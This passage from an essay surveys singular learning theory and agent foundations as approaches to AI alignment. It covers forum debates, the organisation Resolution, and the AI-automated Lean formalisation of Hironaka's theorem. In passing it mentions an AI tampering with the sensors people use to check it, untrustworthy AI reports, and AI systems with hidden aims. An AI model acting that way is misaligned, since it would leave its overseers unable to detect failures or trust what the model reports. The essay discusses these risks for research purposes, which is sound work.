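- use it to predict what trained agents will pursue in new environments, and which internal features determine this
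- do the same for the brain, and so find the format in which people hold their values
- design a training process that gives a network values in the same format

The format of a value matters because two minds can agree until their beliefs about the world change. In one of Baker's examples, a person and an AI system both learn that souls don't exist. The person keeps looking for a way to satisfy the old value. The AI system had only learned to make the people in front of it smile, so it decides that the search wastes resources. Baker hoped that if both held the value in the same format, they would revise it in the same way.

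He was least worried about predicting what algorithms a network will learn, because developmental interpretability already aimed at that. He expected designing the training process to be harder, since it means running the prediction in reverse. The human side needs advances in simulating whole brains. He gave an 80–95% chance that SLT would usefully explain something about brains if it did so for neural networks. When kave pressed him, he explained that the figure mostly reflected how well neural networks already predict brain data. How much SLT helped would depend on theory and brain research improving each other, which he agreed looked unlikely to go well.

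None of these steps is complete. Murfet told Filan in 2024 that Baker and Farrugia-Roberts were working on a reinforcement learning project, but a year later Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues still described reinforcement learning as "a further challenge". Baker was still learning the mathematics of SLT when he set out the plan.

People also have values about how their values should change, and Baker saw that two minds with the same values could end up with very different ones if they differed on this. He mostly expected these higher-level values to be of the same kind as ordinary ones, so that matching the format would handle both. He may be right about the brain, but even if every technical step succeeded, knowing exactly what each person values would not settle disagreements between people, and settling them is also part of specifying what goals a machine should have.

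### The case for replacement

Those who see SLT as a replacement for agent foundations can first point out that the two fields study different things. Agent foundations is about agents in general, including kinds that nobody has built. Altair tests definitions of optimization against a list of examples that includes biological evolution, a ball rolling downhill and a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle. A good definition should make clear which of them count as optimizing and why. SLT researchers could explain every network that companies train and still be unable to answer that question for examples like the bottle cap.

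The standard of success has also changed. Altair calls removing his own confusion the "sole guiding principle" behind his choice of research. He thinks theories of agents could make predictions, but wrote that running experiments at his stage would not be honest, because he would be doing it only to appear scientific. SLT researchers expect ideas to hold up when tested by measurement. The predicted move from pentagon to hexagon passed this test, but the predicted switch to memorising many regression rules failed.

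Deep learning theorists have recognised SLT as close to their own work. In April, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging. They want it to start from a basic description of how networks train, make quantitative predictions and test each major development experimentally. In their survey of neighbouring approaches, they describe the SLT community as "seeking the same goal" with different tools. They trace the origins of developmental interpretability to mechanistic interpretability and do not mention agent foundations in that account.

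Within the study of deep learning, Simon and colleagues also liken their mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and research on a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. Of the three, they place physics farthest from psychology. If SLT belongs with physics, it is far from the questions about goals that agent foundations began with, and other researchers would have to connect the two.

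This evidence is good but not decisive. Simon and colleagues were describing methods and scientific aims, and a researcher can use the same methods to pursue an older worry. The bracket experiment, for example, studies both the mechanics of learning and solutions that look identical in training. The contrast in standards is also incomplete. *Programs as Singularities* consists of definitions, theorems and worked examples, with no measurements of neural networks. The open problems that Simon and colleagues list include how to define a network's features formally and whether deep learning favours functions that are simple in some precise sense, both of which Altair would recognise as requests for a definition.

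The argument for replacement is much stronger for decision theory, an agent's trust in its own reasoning, and corrigibility. SLT researchers have no results and hardly any proposals on these topics, and even a complete theory of how networks learn would not explain how an agent should reason about actions it doesn't take.

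## Where theorists should work, and the two theory teams at Resolution

A theorist who cares about questions that SLT doesn't address can work on them directly, or can start from existing networks and hope to reach those questions later. Researchers have argued about this choice mostly in forum posts and comments, and the best-known critics on both sides don't mention SLT.

### Whether a theory of agents can wait for experiments

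In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) tried to explain why he runs no experiments. Agents are real things, so a theory of them has to fit the world. But he thinks agency doesn't depend on what an agent is made of, and that researchers already have enough information about it but lack the right mathematical objects. He compared the work to computability theory, the study of what computers can and can't do, which Alan Turing developed in the 1930s without experiments.

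Altair believed that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two readers objected that Turing was solving a problem in pure mathematics, posed by David Hilbert, and turned to practical machines later. If they are right, computability theory is a weaker model for Altair's project, because it became useful although nobody was aiming for that, and most pure mathematics never becomes useful.

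Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared agent foundations to string theory. String theorists study energies that no experiment can reach, and he thought agent foundations researchers do something similar by studying idealised superintelligent systems. He wrote of the field's "persistent failure" to connect its ideal models to real systems, and doubted that the models were relevant.

An anonymous commenter who doesn't work on AI safety argued the same case. In their view, a great many mathematical models are as elegant as the ones that predict well but predict badly, and researchers can only tell them apart by experiment. People remember the cases where beautiful mathematics turned out to describe the world and forget the rest. Researchers can also already test their ideas on two imperfect kinds of agent, people and language models, and the models cost very little to query. The commenter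 complained that the field's main ideas predate modern language models and don't account for a system's architecture, training algorithm or data.

That last complaint comes closest to a case for SLT, in which the architecture and the data determine the learning coefficient. But nobody in the exchange mentioned SLT, and the critics wanted experiments, not a different kind of theory. Their argument would count equally against the parts of SLT that consist only of theorems, such as Murfet and Troiani's work on programs.

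Altair replied that Showell had misunderstood him. He wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, not a description of ideal superintelligences, and he worries constantly about whether his assumptions match reality. After a little over three years he had no theory ready to test, and he said he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more years.

A commenter called aysja defended the method by arguing that Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity, Einstein's account of simultaneity and information theory all came largely from thinking. Aysja added that most experiments lead nowhere too, so a low success rate isn't enough to rule out an approach whose rare successes are very valuable. The anonymous critic answered that such ideas survived because scientists later tested and corrected them.

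Cole Wyeth cited his earlier prediction that language models would approximate the universal distribution reasonably well without any extra training. This distribution is algorithmic information theory's ideal predictor, and it favours sequences that short programs can produce. An experiment apparently confirmed the prediction, though Wyeth called the evidence very loose. His example shows that Showell's charge was too sweeping, but SLT has a much better record of predictions precise enough to be proved wrong.

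Two other replies complicate the division into camps. The anonymous critic had quoted Richard Ngo's old argument against reasoning about intelligence by analogy with physics. Ngo replied that he had changed his mind dramatically and now held something close to the view he used to criticise. Kaarel Hänni, posting under his first name, thought it was a mistake even to ask what a "theory of agents" would look like. He expects no final theory, only that a broad study of thinking, which already includes Turing on computation, Gödel on logic and Darwin on evolution, will keep growing. Hänni has since joined Resolution's agent foundations team, so its members don't all share Altair's hope for a counterpart to Newton's *Principia*.

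### The pull of easy problems

The opposite complaint is that researchers choose problems because they can make progress on them. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) compared most of the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

Wentworth explained the pattern with two invented newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when its reports can't be trusted. After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. He produces some small but tangible results and stays. Funders can see Bob's results but can hardly measure whether they make anyone safer. When this happens across a field, most people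 end up working on the easier problems, whether or not those are the ones that matter.

Wentworth thought a second process worked inside people's heads. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people rely on to check it, which would make some failures undetectable. She doesn't know how to begin on that problem, so within seconds she turns to an easier version, and she finds a justification afterwards. Wentworth granted that the easy problems could in principle be the right ones, but he assumed they aren't and referred readers elsewhere for the argument.

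Wentworth does not mention SLT in the post, and nothing in it justifies counting it as an attack on SLT. A critic could easily apply the argument to SLT, since its researchers can run their measurements on any network and get papers accepted at conferences. But as a remedy, Wentworth wanted the field to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, who in his experience see ways to approach the hard problems. His example was the participants at ILIAD, a theory conference. Gietelink Oldenziel, one of the founders of Timaeus, helped to organise that conference, and Timaeus listed Wentworth as an endorser in the same year.

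Reviewers on LessWrong later disagreed about the post. One thought that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was sensible attention to tractable problems, and that he was mostly complaining about other people's taste. The same reviewer reported that, among people connected with ILIAD, Kosoy liked the post but Gietelink Oldenziel objected that Wentworth hadn't tried to understand the work he was criticising. Another reviewer found the description of Carol's flinch insightful but questioned the goal behind it. This reviewer thought alignment might do better as a field that seeks deep scientific understanding than as one organised around solving a single given problem. That view is close to how SLT researchers describe their own work.

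Wentworth's account of selection is plausible, but it can't show which problems people ought to leave, because Wentworth's Bob would look the same to an outsider even if debate were the key to alignment. The account is more useful as a warning to funders, who see Timaeus's papers long before anyone can tell whether the papers bear on extreme risks.

Some critics object to SLT specifically, because they think it describes networks at too low a level. Someone could know exactly how a memory chip stores charge and still not know what a spreadsheet is for. Likewise, a theory of parameters and loss might never explain goals and values, which are what people need to understand. SLT's defenders answer that the gap is smaller than this comparison suggests, because the theory already concerns how data and model structure produce behaviour in new situations. The objection is still serious, because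 nobody has yet gone from explaining how networks match brackets to explaining their goals.

Some agent foundations researchers would advise many newcomers against both fields. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair says that one more person would do more good by slowing AI development than by joining him. He stays in theory because he thinks he is much better suited to it. Gillen, who announced Resolution's agent foundations team, also ranks work to delay or stop the race to superintelligence above technical research. He expects most safety research, including his own, to be of little use if superintelligence arrives soon.

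### One organisation, several bets

Resolution tried to avoid choosing between theories. It launched in 2026 under the name Sequent. Three of its founders came from the UK AI Security Institute: Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from its alignment team, which had run a £30 million research grant programme. Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus. The founders planned a large office in Berkeley, with others working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere, and aimed for 40 to 80 staff within two years.

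The founders objected that AI companies' safety methods work but offer no principled way to predict when they will fail. They wanted reasons to expect that good behaviour in training and testing would carry over to long, large-scale tasks that are hard to control. One kind of reason is a better scientific understanding of deep learning, and SLT falls under this heading. Another is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level, given enough training and data. The founders don't expect to prove this for neural networks, but they want to prove it under stated assumptions about training and then make real training match those assumptions as closely as they can.

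They described every one of these approaches as a bet that could fail, and listed five areas they were interested in:

- scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, such as debate
- learning theory, including SLT
- heuristic arguments, which try to explain what a model knows and to estimate the chance of very rare behaviour
- game theory, including agent foundations
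- personas, the study of simple patterns in how models behave

Each research division has a director who reports to Irving and has substantial freedom over the division's research, culture and hiring. The founders chose this federated structure to keep the focus and distinct character of small teams while sharing the costs of security, engineering and computing. They also expected ideas to spread faster within one organisation. Separate groups that exchange results every six months would have only a handful of exchanges left if superintelligence is a few years away.

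The founders' remark that SLT may supply the knobs but not the settings is part of this plan. For the settings, they looked to scalable oversight rather than agent foundations. In another example, though, they connected learning theory with game theory, which might show that a debate between AI systems is safe when both sides play as well as possible. That result helps only if training produces such players, and learning theory could show whether it does.

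The founders stayed outside the AI companies partly so that they could speak loudly if they found only obstacles, and partly because they thought safety research there had narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. They partly agree with Wentworth on this, although Irving's best-known theoretical work is on debate, the approach Wentworth gave to Bob.

### A separate team for agent foundations

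The agent foundations team came soon afterwards, with Gillen, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Hänni as its first members. Gillen said they would continue in the spirit of MIRI's team and create new theory for understanding minds. He listed work from the tradition they wanted to build on, including logical induction, reflective oracles, corrigibility, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, but not SLT.

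His case for the work is similar to the founders' case for Resolution. Engineers in most fields can reason precisely about situations they have never seen and use that reasoning to make design decisions, but AI researchers can't. Gillen wants a theory that lets people ask exact questions about how a superintelligent system would behave after it has learned extensively, changed itself, and dealt with other agents. He also wants curiosity to guide the team, because he thinks researchers motivated only by fear of catastrophe easily end up avoiding the deepest confusions.

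The two announcements differ on what agent foundations is for. The founders expected that some of its ideas, adapted to existing language models and combined with oversight methods, would be useful well before researchers reach its distant goals. Gillen did not predict such early uses, and said fundamental changes in how people understand minds are necessary before anyone can safely build superintelligence. He also wrote that joining was not meant as a "moral or technical endorsement" of everything else at Resolution, and that he expected to disagree at times with its other parts' priorities. Resolution plans to publish some of the resulting discussions.

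The separate team is evidence that SLT hasn't fully replaced MIRI's programme. Resolution's leaders would have had little reason to hire five people to keep working on MIRI's questions if they believed SLT had answered them or made them pointless. The team also counts against the simplest version of continuation, in which SLT inherited the programme, because the people with the best claim to MIRI's tradition say they are continuing it themselves, separately from the SLT researchers.

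Resolution backs approaches that it expects may fail, so a team's presence there doesn't mean the leadership thinks its questions are the right ones. Resolution also organises all its research into divisions, so putting two teams in separate divisions doesn't mean their questions are separate. SLT could still answer part of the problem of unwanted goals, whichever team its researchers are in. Gillen's refusal to endorse was general. The specific worry he mentioned was about automated research, and he did not criticise SLT.

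Joint work would be better evidence that the two programmes depend on each other. For example, Gillen's team might use measurements from SLT to test a theory of concepts, or SLT researchers might need the team's definition of a goal. Neither announcement reports such a result.

### Hironaka's theorem in a week

Automation affects the choice between the fields because it changes which parts of the work need a person. In October 2026 Resolution formalised Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities, which SLT's learning coefficients depend on. Formalising a proof means writing it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step.

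According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 478*, a newsletter on AI research, one researcher first wrote two plans with the help of AI agents. The first was a broad outline that a person could follow, and the second was a 112-page plan that broke the proof into very small steps that stayed close to the published literature. A lead agent then assigned the work. Some agents did the mathematics informally, others wrote Lean, and others checked that the project was still on course. Beyond the plans, the agents needed little structure except some skills saved from earlier projects.

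The job took about a week and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean. It cost an estimated $135,000, or about 23 cents a line. That total is slightly less than the $143,200 the Timaeus founders used to test their research programme in 2023. The agents read about 100 billion tokens, nine-tenths of them cached from earlier reading, and wrote about 300 million, or roughly 500 for each line in the final library.

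The theorem was already known, so the library's value is in the further work it makes possible. Resolution says it has already used the library to extend parts of SLT and can now automate more of the theory. It next aims to understand sampling better, since LLC estimates, susceptibilities and patterning all rely on it. Clark drew the broader lesson that a startup can now plan around mathematics that was once too expensive and slow for almost anyone to attempt.

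Hironaka's theorem suited the agents unusually well, because mathematicians had settled its statement and written out its proof in detail. SLT's main gaps lack this groundwork. Researchers haven't even agreed on what statement to prove about the link between gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior, for example, so the agents would have had no 112-page plan to follow.

Other groups soon worked on a larger scale. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, published on 4 November, announced a formal version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. It runs to about 16 million lines, some 27 times the length of Resolution's library. In December, Bhatt and Kollár (2026), in *Resolutions*, released about 4.5 million lines of Lean that an anonymous person had sent them. The code proves resolution of singularities in positive and mixed characteristic, which involve number systems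 that Hironaka's theorem doesn't cover. SLT needs only the classical case, so the result doesn't directly help alignment, but it matters to geometers considering a change of field. Part of SLT's appeal was that geometers could bring skills that few people had, and AI systems can now supply much of that skill.

Theorists still have to decide what to prove and whether the formal version means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45% came with Lean code, and three of those without it have since been retracted over a sign error. According to the post, Lean code written by AI carries an important signal, but readers should run certain tests before relying on it. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its definitions, but not that a definition of "agent" captures what people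 fear about agents, or that a theorem about Bayesian learners applies to a network trained by gradient descent.

SLT's definitions are settled, so AI systems can extend the theory now, and researchers can test the results on networks. Agent foundations researchers are still looking for the right definitions. Resolution's founders suggested that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and said that AI systems do not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. A theorist who wants quick results with the help of AI therefore has good reason to choose SLT. One who would rather do what AI systems still do badly has a reason to choose agent foundations, but may have no quick way to find out that the work has gone wrong.

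### Doubts about automated alignment research

Resolution's founders were not confident that automation would succeed in time, even if the AI systems had no hidden aims. Language models make mistakes, and some of those mistakes are very hard to catch where research depends on judgement. The founders pointed to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, for a detailed treatment. The founders' approach is to filter ideas by both proof and experiment, since a mistaken idea is less likely to pass both. They admitted that their theories would describe simplified cases, so an experiment could add confidence even after a formal proof.

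That method suits SLT much better than agent foundations. Researchers can check a formula for the LLC in a small network within days, but nobody knows what experiment would show that a definition of trust is wrong. Gillen said he joined Resolution partly for the chance to speed up research with AI, though he said it wasn't clear how much it would help. He had also worried that Resolution's work on automation might improve AI capabilities and shorten the time left. His best guess was that Resolution would make good use of existing systems and avoid research that improves general-purpose ones.

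Others doubt that any such organisation can succeed. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a debate between Yudkowsky and Irving about Resolution's plans, held at the third ILIAD conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was probably beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, the choice between SLT and agent foundations matters much less than whether anyone slows AI development.

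Young theorists face a more immediate problem, because Resolution's founders said they would hire experienced researchers and did not plan to take on people who still needed substantial mentoring. The founders acknowledged that this could harm those people's prospects, and that new ideas become more valuable once AI systems can carry them out. They asked for suggestions, such as postdoc-style positions. Gillen's team intends to hire interns and junior researchers after it has recruited more experienced people.
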